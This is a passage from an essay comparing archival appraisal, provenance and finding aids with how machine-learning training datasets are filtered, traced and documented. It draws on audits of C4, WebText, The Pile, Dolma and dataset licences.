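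Deas and colleagues also estimated that African American Language made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. These estimates depend on a dialect classifier trained on Twitter posts, which worked poorly on web pages. When native speakers checked texts from C4, they found features of the dialect in only 45% of those to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, and in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and names of musicians.

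Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary conversation than song lyrics or tweets. Few such transcripts are online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. If so, a fairer filter would help less than the interviews that Jo and Gebru proposed.

### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

The makers of C4 filtered it with a list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words", originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. They removed every document that contained any word on the list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited this step by comparing C4 with a version made without the filter.

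The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were therefore more than three times as long on average as those that remained. The rule predictably removes more of the longer documents. If each word has a probability *q* of being on the list, a document of *n* words survives with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. When *q* is one in 10,000, a 400-word advertisement has a 96% chance of surviving, and a 10,000-word report has a 37% chance. Words in real documents are not independent, but longer documents are still more likely to be removed.

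Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into groups by their vocabulary. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, while other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Among the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be filtered out. In a small manual sample, 22% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive.

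Dodge and colleagues also estimated that the word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. Deas and colleagues later had trouble with the same dialect classifier, so some of the removed documents classified as African American English may be lyrics or pages about rap music. The gap is large enough that a real difference seems likely, but the exact rates are doubtful. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using word lists to filter web data.

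Toxicity classifiers score a whole sentence or document, so a single word doesn't necessarily decide the result. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared seven filters on samples of Common Crawl, counting how many mentions of people with Wikidata entries each filter would remove. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, though they also removed a slightly larger share of mentions of women than of men.

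Filtering for quality does not also remove harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier built a quality filter that used OpenWebText, a copy of WebText, as its example of good text. The filter kept 55% of all sentences, but 69% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had marked as harmful. Developers who want to remove both low-quality and harmful material therefore have to judge each separately.

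A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at more ways of mentioning people. It compared four filters on sentences that at least one of them had flagged. C4's word list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For sentences that mentioned Central Americans, the list had flagged 99.3%, while the toxicity classifier used in Dolma had flagged 8.1%. These percentages are not removal rates for the web as a whole, because every sentence in the set had already failed at least one filter, but they do suggest that the word list caused more of the problem than the classifier did.

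Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the material the filters had flagged. For example, they would have kept a description of how to examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had rejected. The figure is probably too high for flagged text in general, because the researchers included extra sentences on which the filters disagreed.

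The students wanted to remove some advertisements for sex workers because the wording was degrading, and to keep others because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented. C4's word list could not account for both reasons.

### Privacy, duplicates and test data

Privacy filters usually look for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and developers delete or mask the matches. Desai and colleagues object that this treats privacy as a property of particular strings of characters, when it also depends on context. A filter can miss a forum post that describes a neighbour's illness if the post contains no phone number, yet flag a business's published contact details. At Hoover, by contrast, a member of staff can remove the post and keep the contact details.

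Developers search for repeated documents or passages and keep fewer copies, on the assumption that repetition adds little. Removing duplicates also reduces a privacy risk, since models are more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data. Developers have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates. An archivist might keep two copies of a leaflet because one has a reader's notes in the margin. A historian might also want to know how often a web page was copied, as evidence of how widely people read it.

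Developers remove test data, largely regardless of the text's worth, because a model's score may reflect memory if it was trained on the test. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches with well-known tests, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. For tests that required a model to write text, such as summaries, C4 contained between 2% and 25% of the expected answers. For one reading test based on Wikipedia, it contained 54% of the sentences that the model had to judge.

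Filters that remove test material from training data can never be complete, because researchers keep publishing new tests. They can also remove valuable material, as when OpenAI left all of Wikipedia out of WebText to avoid overlap with its tests. Desai and colleagues find no close parallel to this filtering in archives, although archivists do consider how their choices will affect later research.

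### Three datasets, different choices

Desai and colleagues compared how well-known datasets handled these problems, including WebText, The Pile and Dolma:

| | WebText (2019) | The Pile (2020) | Dolma (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | At least three net upvotes on Reddit | Standard tool for the Common Crawl part; no filter for other sources | Rules, some from earlier datasets |
| Toxic language | Blocklist | Mostly documented; some sources left out | Classifiers and rules adapted to each source |
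| Private information | No published measures | No specific measures; creators noted that the data were public | Removal of duplicates, email addresses, phone numbers and computer addresses; individuals can ask for removal |
| Test data | All of Wikipedia removed | Creators noted the problem but did not act | Documents removed if they shared paragraphs with selected tests |

The Pile left more decisions to later users, who could consult its documentation on toxic language and do their own filtering. Dolma made more of them itself and published the details. It also checked how its toxicity classifier treated different English dialects, which Stranisci and Hardmeier describe as a notable exception in the field.

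Documentation doesn't always make clear how a dataset was filtered. Stranisci and Hardmeier write that The Pile's creators used a profanity checker to remove toxic text, but Desai and colleagues say that the creators mostly documented such text. Lucy and colleagues list a quality classifier for The Pile that used pages linked from Reddit as its good examples, but the comparison by Desai and colleagues doesn't include this classifier. If researchers who study filters give different accounts of a fairly well-documented dataset, an ordinary user has little chance of working out how a poorly documented one was filtered.

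Many developers publish little about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of a filter for harmful content in the reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. In its report on Gemma, Google said in general terms that it had used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text.

### Silences in archives

Human selection leaves people out too. Archival scholars use the phrase "silences of the archives" for what is missing through chance, circumstance or deliberate omission. Gururangan and colleagues raise this objection to Jo and Gebru's proposal, noting that archives have favored the voices of colonizers over those of the people they colonized. A developer who replaced a quality filter with a committee might only change which voices are favored.

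Jo and Gebru acknowledged in 2020 that selection concentrates power. They pointed to two safeguards, review by several people and governing bodies, within and across institutions, that can audit collectors. Written reasons also help, because they give critics something specific to dispute, which a quality score of 0.2 does not. If a curator rejects a collection because another archive already documents the same community, someone from that community can check whether this is true.

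One advantage of automated filters is that other people can rerun them. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's word list because the list was public and they could obtain the text it had removed. If an archive destroys the papers it rejects, nobody can repeat the appraisal, however good the notes are. A developer who published both the filter and the reasons for choosing it would make the selection easier to challenge than most archival decisions. But people can't object unless they know their writing was excluded, and few website owners would find out.

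Archivists can also keep offensive material and add an explanation. In colonial collections, they have asked experts and members of affected groups to help identify and annotate hateful language. Desai and colleagues want dataset developers to consult communities, and those communities could help define quality or toxicity for automated filters. This would need far fewer people than reading every document, though Desai and colleagues warn that it could put more work on groups that are already marginalized.

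Members of a single community may also disagree about the criteria. When Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language which texts were appropriate for a model to generate, they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. They agreed no more often than chance about which texts reinforced stereotypes. Developers would still have to decide whose view to follow, but they could at least record why.

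## Recording where material came from: two meanings of provenance

To judge a document, a later reader needs to know where it came from as well as why somebody kept it. Archivists and machine-learning researchers both call this origin provenance. Archivists mean the context in which a record was created, while machine-learning researchers usually mean data lineage, the traced chain of sources, copies and changes behind a dataset.

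Jo and Gebru say little about provenance. The word appears once in their paper, in the list of things that curators at Hoover check during appraisal. Archival scholars have since taken up the topic, including Emily Maemura of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. She argues that any lessons from archives have to take account of provenance, because so much of archival theory and practice is based on it.

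### Grouping records by creator

French archivists used to rearrange records by subject, according to the Society of American Archivists. A prefect's letter about a bridge might go into a pile on roads, away from the rest of the prefect's correspondence. On 24 April 1841, the Ministry of the Interior sent the archivists of the French departments a circular telling them to keep documents from the same body together. Duchein (1997), in *Le principe de provenance et la pratique du tri, du classement*, names the historian Natalis de Wailly as the circular's author and calls it the first official statement of the principle. The records that one person or organization creates and accumulates are called a *fonds*, and the rule against mixing one fonds with another is called *respect des fonds*.

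Archivists adopted the rule of grouping records by creator partly because of the volume of records they received. The Society of American Archivists notes that regrouping records from different agencies by subject came to seem impractical, particularly as agencies transferred more and more of them.

The second part of the principle, according to Society of American Archivists guidance, is that archivists should keep records in the order their creator kept them. German archivists called this the *Registraturprinzip*, and English speakers call it original order. The French did not at first insist on it. An archivist who finds a folder clearly out of sequence will put it back in its place, so original order is not always the order in which the boxes arrive.

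Duchein's reason for keeping records together, given in the Society of American Archivists' entry on *respect des fonds*, is that an organization accumulates them in the course of its work. Each document therefore has its meaning as part of a whole, unlike an object that a collector has picked out. For example, a copy of a report in a minister's files is evidence that the minister's office received it.

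Archivists call the link between records from the same activity the archival bond. The arrangement of paper files makes this link visible. Electronic records have no single physical sequence, so someone has to record the links explicitly.

These rules are often hard to apply. Duchein, in *Theoretical Principles and Practical Problems of Respect des fonds in Archival Science*, admits that the principle is "easier to state than to define". The University of Melbourne's *Provenance, Context and Description* mentions records that several people created or owned together, and records that later users rearranged for their own purposes. The New York Public Library's *Original Order* notes that archivists devised the guidance for the paper records of government agencies, and that the order, ownership and origin of digital files can be more ambiguous.

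In the 1960s, the Australian archivist Peter Scott proposed a way around some of these problems. Archivists would preserve the order of items within each series, but instead of trying to assign every series to one creator, they would write down how agencies, series and items were related over time. A record could then be linked to several creators without anyone moving it. This version of archival provenance looks the easiest to apply to a dataset, since a database can store any number of links for each document.

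### The birchbark journal

Since then, archivists have also widened their idea of who or what counts as a record's origin. Tom Nesmith, a Canadian archival scholar, uses the term societal provenance for the social and historical circumstances in which people create a record and pass it on. His example is a journal that the fur trader Steinbruck kept on birchbark in 1802–03.

Under the traditional principle, the journal's creator is Steinbruck, or perhaps the North West Company, which employed him. According to the bookseller Blackwell's description of a modern facsimile, Steinbruck used birchbark because the company required a daily journal, he ran out of paper in a hard winter, and the post had birchbark sheets for patching canoes.

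Nesmith adds that Aboriginal communities already wrote on birchbark and that Steinbruck had married an Aboriginal woman. A paper shortage explains why he needed something else to write on, and the local practice may explain why he thought of birchbark. Relations between Europeans and Aboriginal people affected both the trade and the journal that recorded it. The journal's later history includes the family that kept it and the editors and translators who turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999.

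Other archivists have extended the idea to communities. In *Whose provenance?*, Boiteau (2024) discusses the archives of Canada's National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation and argues for a plurality of provenance. Archivists there have had to acknowledge that archives took part in colonization and that traditional archival practice silenced some of the people in the records. A government office's file about a child may also be part of that child's history, but under a strict reading of respect des fonds, only the office counts as the file's provenance.

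### What a line of text no longer shows

Data lineage usually starts with a single item or dataset rather than a whole body of records. A full lineage record lists where the item came from, who copied or changed it, when, and under what licence. An invented example shows what such a record can and cannot restore.

Suppose a tenants' association posts a letter from the landlord on its website under the heading "What they told us". The letter includes the sentence "The boiler is safe, and nobody needs to move out." The next post is an engineer's report of a gas leak. A crawler fetches both pages, and a program extracts the main text and drops the headings, menus and links. A quality filter then discards the engineer's report because it consists mostly of measurements. The developers shuffle the remaining documents so that the model does not train on all the pages of one site in a row. The letter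 is now one of billions of documents, without its heading or the engineer's report, and it reads as a plain statement that a boiler is safe.

| What the line no longer shows | What would preserve it |
|---|---|
| The web address, the date of the crawl and any licence | A lineage record for the document |
| The heading, and the fact that a program removed it | A lineage record that includes every processing step |
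| The engineer's report that came next | Original order: links between posts, and a note that a filter discarded one |
| The association's other posts | Respect des fonds: a way to find everything from the same creator |
| Why the association published a letter it disputed, and who was afraid to comment | Research into the people and their circumstances, as in societal provenance |

Shuffling does little harm if each document keeps its web address, because a program can use the addresses to regroup each site's pages. But an address identifies the creator only roughly, since a blogging platform hosts thousands of unrelated writers and an association may post on several platforms. Developers mostly train language models on the text alone, so even a complete lineage record in a separate file will not usually affect what the model learns.

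WebText lost context in a similar way. A Reddit user could link to a page to recommend it or to mock it, and three upvotes look the same in both cases. The Reddit discussion would often show which the user meant, but OpenAI published too little about its scraping for readers to trace a page back to that discussion.

### Tracing licences

Many datasets lack even the basic facts in the table's first row. To find out how many, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining, so the results do not cover web crawls.

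The annotators gathered all the licence information they could find in the papers and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three websites where people share or list datasets. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had applied to the data, and set aside licences that covered only the accompanying code. They classified each licence by whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, or required people to release adaptations on the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest conditions.

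| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence listed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Same category as the audit found, including "no licence" | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Wrong category, among datasets with a listed licence | 33% | 54% | 14% |

The annotators reduced the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30% by tracing the sources themselves. This was useful because a blank entry on a website could mean either that the authors had chosen no licence or that nobody had copied the licence across, and a cautious developer would have to avoid the dataset in both cases.

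Mahari and colleagues report error rates of more than 50%, but they count a missing licence as an error whenever the annotators had found a licence. The last row of the table, calculated from their published counts, excludes missing licences. Hugging Face's error rate is still above 50%, while the rate for Papers with Code is much lower.

The most dangerous mistake for a company is to treat restricted data as commercially usable. The annotators classified 432 datasets as non-commercial or academic only. Hugging Face listed 122 of these as available for commercial use, GitHub 58 and Papers with Code seven. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors to these sites often mistook code licences for data licences.

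Some of the errors depend on a legal judgement. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. Mahari and colleagues treated these terms, which made up 12.3% of the licences they recorded, as a non-commercial licence. They acknowledge that the terms are a contract, which may not bind someone who obtained the output from a third party.

### From licences to the terms of the source

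A dataset's licence can be stated correctly on every website and still conflict with the terms under which its makers obtained the contents. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2025) therefore traced both the licences and the source terms in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*. They enlarged the audit to 3,916 datasets from 1990 to 2024, made up of 3,717 text datasets, again for training after pretraining, 95 speech datasets and 104 video datasets. For each dataset, annotators followed the chain of websites, code repositories and papers back to the original sources and noted any restrictions there.

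| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction from a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content with such a restriction but a permissive or missing dataset licence | 79% | 55% | 65% |

The last two rows measure content in tokens of text or hours of recording, so large datasets count for more. The annotators also judged the terms for each dataset as a whole, so a huge dataset with one restricted source adds all its text to the total. The 99.8% therefore does not mean that nearly every sentence came from a restricted source. Even so, a developer who checked only a dataset's own licence would often have missed a restriction.

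The restrictions on text often came from OpenAI or another company whose model had generated some of the text. Those on speech and video often came from websites, especially YouTube, which supplied 69% of the speech and 71% of the video. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site, even if a video's uploader chose a permissive licence. Whether courts would enforce such terms is unsettled, and Longpre and colleagues leave developers to decide which restrictions to respect.

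They also recorded where the makers of each dataset were based. Organizations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the content in each medium. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country has an equal share and approaches 1 when one country has almost everything. The coefficient was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. None of the three had changed significantly since 2013, although the number of countries had risen.

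Longpre and colleagues defined a dataset's creator as an organization that helped release it for machine learning. Their definition excludes the people who wrote the text or appear in the videos.

### Maemura's critique

Maemura objects to this narrow idea of a creator, drawing on a close reading of the licence audit and a position paper from the same group, *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024).

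In Maemura's reading, the group borrows its idea of authenticity from computational science, where researchers trace data so that others can check and repeat a result. This makes training data look like objective evidence and lends credibility to the products that companies build from it. Among creators, the position paper focuses on artists and writers with copyrights to protect and gives little attention to people who label data. Tracing provenance then becomes mainly a search for a single rights holder, and fear of lawsuits counts for more than ethical duties.

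The claim about a single owner is too strong. The audits allow a dataset to have several creators, and they trace licences back through earlier versions. The position paper also discusses bias, and suggests that a community might not want a face recognition system to represent it at all. But Maemura is right about what the audits record. They list universities, companies and other organizations as creators, and cover the people who wrote the posts under source names such as "reddit" and "twitter". A similar audit of the birchbark journal would probably have found the trader, the company and the book's publisher, and missed the Aboriginal practice of writing on bark.

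Maemura draws three lessons for machine learning. The first is that evidence is always partial and political. Verne Harris, who worked with the government archives of apartheid South Africa, called what survives for researchers "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver", because officials had destroyed some records and archivists had selected from the rest. Maemura also cites Kieran Hegarty, who studied national web archives and found that absence can also reflect people's own choices about where they appear, so a missing record is not always a gap that someone should fill. The scarce photographs of women in the United Arab Emirates may be an example.

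Maemura's second lesson is to consider relationships beyond the one between a work and its owner. The archival scholars Michelle Caswell and Marika Cifor argue that archivists have responsibilities to a record's creator, the people it describes, those who use it and the wider community. For the letter about the boiler, these people would include the landlord, any tenants it names, someone who asks a chatbot about gas safety, and the neighbours. Only the landlord is likely to hold the copyright. Archivists have developed ways to give the others a say, which are part of the question of consent.

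Third, a documentation standard cannot solve every problem of provenance. A form with a box for "source", for example, would not prompt anyone to ask why a tenants' association had published its landlord's letter. Archivists describing a collection look for evidence about its creator and make inferences from it, so their description is an interpretation that later readers can revise. Maemura wants AI developers to employ trained "data archivists" for this work and to involve the people behind the data.

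In the talk *Archives as Data and Data as Archives*, Maemura also considers how four traditional properties of archives apply to training datasets: authenticity, interrelatedness, provenance and uniqueness. Uniqueness seems to apply less well, because people freely copy popular datasets, although a particular combination of web pages may exist nowhere else.

Maemura's argument has limits as a guide to practice. It rests on the work of one research group, which Maemura considers representative. It does not include a trial on a dataset or an estimate of how many data archivists a collection of billions of pages would need.

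### What lineage is good for

Lineage has practical uses even when a record's full social history is unknown. The first is licensing. In a US copyright case, a claimant has to show that the defendant had access to the work, so it matters which datasets a developer used and what they contained. Longpre and colleagues add that developers could use the same information to avoid producing close copies and to comply with the licences on fine-tuning data.

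The second is removal. LAION-5B, a large dataset of images and captions, was removed from Hugging Face because of reports that it contained child sexual abuse images. Good lineage records let people find every later dataset that includes the same files. Removing something from a trained model is much harder. Longpre and colleagues found in a 2024 review that methods for doing this often failed to remove the information fully or damaged the model's other abilities. They concluded that developers need to understand their data before training.

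Lineage also helps researchers reproduce results. They need to know which version of a dataset a model was trained on, whether it contained the test questions, and whether another model wrote some of it. Such synthetic text is becoming more common. In the cross-media audit's text datasets, it grew from less than 0.1% of the amount of text from online encyclopedias in 2020 to 10% of that amount in 2024.

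For these tasks, an accurate address and processing history are more useful than a description of the author's social world. A developer who receives a removal request needs to find the copies quickly. Context matters when someone has to decide what a document means, whether it is fair to use it, or whom to ask. In practice, lineage still comes first, because nobody can ask the tenants' association about its letter without knowing which website it came from. The two kinds of provenance conflict mainly when developers assume that a valid licence settles whether they should use a document.

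Companies also have a reason not to disclose their data's lineage, since naming their sources could bring lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could offer some legal protection to organizations that disclose their sources, and several governments have begun to require disclosure.

### Attaching provenance to the data

Most lineage records are in a separate file, which people can lose or leave behind when they copy the data. In *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira (2026) propose putting the record inside each image file. JSON-LD is a standard text format in which labels can link to shared definitions on the web, so different programs interpret them the same way. A developer writes down an image's origin and changes in this format and stores them in the image file's metadata. A program can later extract this information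 and, for instance, find every image from one source.

They demonstrated the method on a computer-generated picture of two dogs in a park. The record gives the date, the version of the image generator, the prompt and the random seed. It also lists requirements for the picture, such as showing a dog in a park setting. But the name in the record is "image_of_person". The name may be left over from an earlier test, but it shows that an embedded record can be wrong, and the mistake then goes wherever the file goes.

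Vonderhaar and colleagues collected the information by hand. They expect that this would be easy to automate, but that storing and searching records for hundreds of thousands of images would still be difficult. They say that embedding prevents data loss, but this is true only while the metadata survives, and many programs and websites strip it when they resize or convert a picture. The method also does not protect against tampering, which they leave to future work.

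The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, has a standard that uses cryptography to attach a history to images, video, audio and some documents, so that later readers can detect tampering. Libraries, archives and museums are interested in this kind of work. *Call to Action CAP for LAMs* (2026) describes content authenticity and provenance as long-standing archival principles, and warns that institutions face growing expectations to document how AI has affected their collections. A cryptographic signature can help show that nobody has altered the landlord's letter since the association posted it, but it can't show that the boiler was safe.

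A line of plain text has no reserved space for metadata, so text datasets have to store it elsewhere. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project that keeps provenance records in a registry. Each record has a permanent identifier and gives a dataset's origin, chain of custody and licence in JSON-LD. The developers have tried the format on DFM Mímir, the Danish Foundation Models project's training corpus, checking it dataset by dataset.

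Sourcelume's second type of record lists the datasets a model was trained on and the number of tokens from each, much as software companies list the components of a program. A company can mark its list as complete, partial or undisclosed. The project publishes claims in a form that other people can check, but Nierbeck and Goodyear say it does not judge whether a licence claim is true. Having claims in this form would have made the Data Provenance Initiative's work much easier. Sourcelume's maintainers can also correct a central record when a licence changes, whereas embedded records would need correcting in every copy.

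Both systems record lineage. Researchers at Northeastern University are trying to include more of the history that interests archivists. Their *Data Ark* presents the AI Provenance Index, in which specialists in art history, museum studies, digital humanities and AI are developing ways to document, cite and interpret training datasets.

Pejathaya (2026), in *New Open-Access Article*, summarizes an argument by Frances Corry of the University of Pittsburgh, who traces the influence of archival ideas on dataset documentation such as datasheets. Corry then asks whether archives could in turn borrow the transparency practices that AI researchers have developed for training data. An archive's users can usually find out what a collection contains, but often not how the archive acquired it.

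## Describing collections: finding aids, datasheets and how well they are filled in

Archivists put what they know about a collection's origin and contents into a finding aid, which readers consult before they ask for any boxes. According to the Society of American Archivists' dictionary, a finding aid often explains who created the material and how the archive acquired and processed it. It also gives the collection's size, subjects, media and arrangement, and lists its series and folders. American archivists adopted the term in the 1930s and 1940s for the various paper tools they used to keep track of their holdings.

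Archivists describe a group of records before they describe the items in it. The Society of American Archivists' *Describing Archives* (2020), the US standard for writing these descriptions, gives the example of a prominent family's papers that include one letter from George Washington, filed with a distant cousin's correspondence. An archivist can mention Washington in the description of that file, but describing the whole collection as being about him would be misleading.

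### Standards for content, structure and terms

Jo and Gebru note that archivists follow three kinds of standard, which keep descriptions consistent across institutions. A content standard, such as *Describing Archives*, sets out what information to give. A structure standard sets out how to organize that information in a file. The best known is Encoded Archival Description (EAD), a set of tags that software can read. A value standard sets out which terms to use, as the Library of Congress Subject Headings do for topics.

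Suppose a collection contains papers about railways in Montana. The content standard requires the archivist to mention the topic in a note on the collection's scope. The value standard supplies the heading "Railroads—Montana", so that archives use the same term instead of choosing between "trains" and "railways". The structure standard provides a tag that marks the heading as a subject. Software can then find every collection with that heading, in any archive that follows the same standards.

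*Describing Archives* defines 25 elements of description, but a basic record needs only nine of them. The table uses these nine to describe WebText, the dataset used to train GPT-2, as if an archive held it.

| Required element | Possible entry for WebText |
|---|---|
| Reference code | None; the archive would assign one |
| Name and location of repository | OpenAI, San Francisco |
| Title | WebText |
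| Date | Links posted on Reddit up to December 2017 |
| Extent | 8 million documents, about 40 gigabytes |
| Creator, if known | OpenAI as collector; many unnamed authors |
| Scope and content | Text of web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes |
| Conditions of access | Never released |
| Languages | Mainly English |

OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 supplies nearly all the information in the archival minimum, so even a thinly documented dataset can come close to meeting it. The minimum is deliberately low because the Society of American Archivists wants every collection to have some description, however basic, and wants archivists to add detail only when users need it or the archive's mission calls for it.

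### Recording decisions as well as contents

Archivists also have to document what they have done to the records, including their appraisal decisions, and to be open about what they know, what they don't know and how they found out. The Society of American Archivists' guidance on appraisal information includes a note about patient files from New York State hospitals such as Binghamton and Pilgrim. The State Archives would keep every file from before 1920 but only a sample of the later ones, because there were more than 110,000 cubic feet of them. It chose the sample to cover particular groups of patients, treatments and regions, and would also keep all admission and discharge ledgers. A historian who counted the surviving files without reading this note might conclude that admissions fell sharply in 1920.

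Archivists do not always have to write such notes. Appraisal is an "added value" element in the standard. A later version from the Society of American Archivists kept it optional, although it added a compulsory statement of the rights in the description itself. The Library of Congress's *Encoded Archival Description Tag Library* includes a tag for appraisal, but an archivist can leave it out. *Accession Record Elements* provides for appraisal decisions in the record that archivists make when they take in material. The reasons may therefore be in an archive's own files but not in the published finding aid. Jo and Gebru's account of written appraisal decisions describes rigorous practice, so a finding aid may contain less than their account suggests.

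Finding aids have more ordinary gaps as well. In *Thresholds for Discovery*, Bron, Proffitt and Washburn (2013) analysed more than 120,000 EAD finding aids and calculated the percentage that used each element at least once. Many of the elements that online search systems need had only medium or low use. Hanging Together's *How well does EAD tag usage support finding aid discovery* reports similar results from a later analysis of finding aids from other institutions. One likely reason is that archives seldom revise a finding aid after publishing it, although the US standard treats description as ongoing work.

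### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

Machine-learning researchers have developed similar documents. Gebru and colleagues first circulated their proposal for datasheets in 2018, two years before Jo and Gebru's comparison with archives. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot note in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (2024) that the idea came from the electronics industry. Also in 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. Cushing and colleagues describe datasheets as a development parallel to the archival comparison. If archival ideas influenced datasheets, as Corry argues, they must have done so before the 2020 paper and through another source.

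Researchers at Google later developed data cards. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) say they borrowed their methods from human-centred design, participatory design and research on human-computer interaction. Parallel invention therefore explains much of the resemblance between these forms and finding aids.

| Form | What its authors have to explain | Closest archival counterpart |
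|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Who made the dataset and why; what it contains; how they collected, cleaned and labelled it; suitable uses; distribution and maintenance | Notes on creator, scope, acquisition and access |
| Data statement | Which variety of a language the texts represent; who produced and who annotated them; the setting; why the authors chose these texts | Biographical history of the creator, and scope note |
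| Data card | 31 themes, including funding, original sources, reasons for creating the dataset, exclusions, known biases and differences between versions | A finding aid with several levels of detail |

The properties of a dataset that a data statement describes can affect how well a model works. For example, Giner-Miguelez and colleagues write that a model trained on recordings of Australian speakers might be less accurate for users in the United States.

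Pushkarna and colleagues spent two years developing data cards with 12 teams, which produced 22 cards. The questions on the cards have three levels of detail. For sensitive information, for example, the first question is whether the dataset includes attributes such as race or religion, and the second is whether the team collected each attribute on purpose or whether someone could infer it from other data. The third is why the team included these attributes and how this might affect the dataset's use. Teams found the first kind of question easiest to answer, but the answers helped readers relatively little. They found the third kind hardest because they had to write down things they knew but had never put into words.

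Datasheets and data cards both cover recommended and unsuitable uses, but none of the 25 elements of archival description in *Describing Archives* is for either. An archivist expects readers to bring their own questions, while a dataset's makers usually have particular tasks in mind.

The forms lack other archival features. A data card covers the criteria for including and excluding data, but it is not the running record of what went in or out that Jo and Gebru wanted. The Danish Dynaword project comes closer by recording why it rejects a source for poor quality. Datasheets also usually describe a dataset as a whole, but a corpus that combines a dozen sources needs a description of each one and of how they fit together, as in a finding aid with separate entries for each series.

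The forms also have no equivalent of subject headings. Two teams can describe the same kind of source in different words, so software cannot easily match their answers. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that dataset authors at one conference followed various frameworks, and even those using the same framework reported different things.

### Versions for heritage collections

Libraries and archives have since adapted these forms for their own digital collections. Cushing and colleagues list several of these adaptations and observe that they put more weight on machine-readable files, because institutions need the descriptions to work with their existing catalogues.

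The data-envelope, which Luthra and Eskevich proposed in 2024, combines parts of earlier documentation frameworks in a modular, machine-readable form, with particular attention to legal and ethical questions. It is meant for humanities scholars and the public as well as for people who train models. Luthra and Eskevich tried it on data from the Huygens Institute, a Dutch centre for research on history and culture.

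Lee's "Collections as ML Data" checklist is for a different user, a researcher starting a machine-learning project with a library's or museum's collection. The researcher works through the questions during the project and can publish the answers with the results. A datasheet for digitized newspapers would describe the newspapers, while the checklist also covers what the researcher did with them. Maemura doubts that a standard can settle questions of provenance but has worked with Helena Byrne on datasheets for web archives.

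### Searching a corpus instead of describing it

A dataset of billions of web pages is too large for anyone to write a folder list. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers typically release such datasets with a description of how they made them but no documentation of what they contain. The minimum for archival description is nearly the reverse, since archivists must describe the contents but may leave out the reasons for selection.

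Elazar and colleagues built two tools to fill this gap. One is a search engine that finds every document containing a word or phrase. The other counts things across a whole dataset, such as email addresses or the documents from each website. An exact list of every ten-word sequence in a large corpus would not fit in a computer's memory, so for such tasks the second tool converts each sequence into a short code and counts the codes. Two sequences sometimes get the same code, which makes the counts slightly inaccurate.

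They used the tools for 16 kinds of analysis on ten datasets totaling more than 35 terabytes. About half of the documents in RedPajama, a large dataset for language models, were duplicates. More than 60% of those in The Pile were too, though its makers had deliberately repeated some sources. The Pile also had 7,533 documents that contained only spaces and similar characters, and its longest document was a social-science encyclopedia of 28 million tokens. In LAION-2B-en, a dataset of image captions, about 6% of the entries came from a single address belonging to the shopping platform Shopify.

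An archivist who surveyed the boxes would probably have noticed the encyclopedia and listed it in the finding aid. The developers had not documented findings like these, which suggests that they may know little about a dataset's contents when they release it.

An earlier tool, ROOTS Search, lets people search the multilingual corpus that BigScience assembled for its language model BLOOM. It covers only that corpus, whereas Elazar and colleagues designed theirs so that people could compare datasets and add new ones. Searching helps most when users already know what to look for, such as their own name or a question from a test. It does not give newcomers an overview, and it cannot find pages that a filter removed from the finished dataset.

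### An audit of NeurIPS datasets

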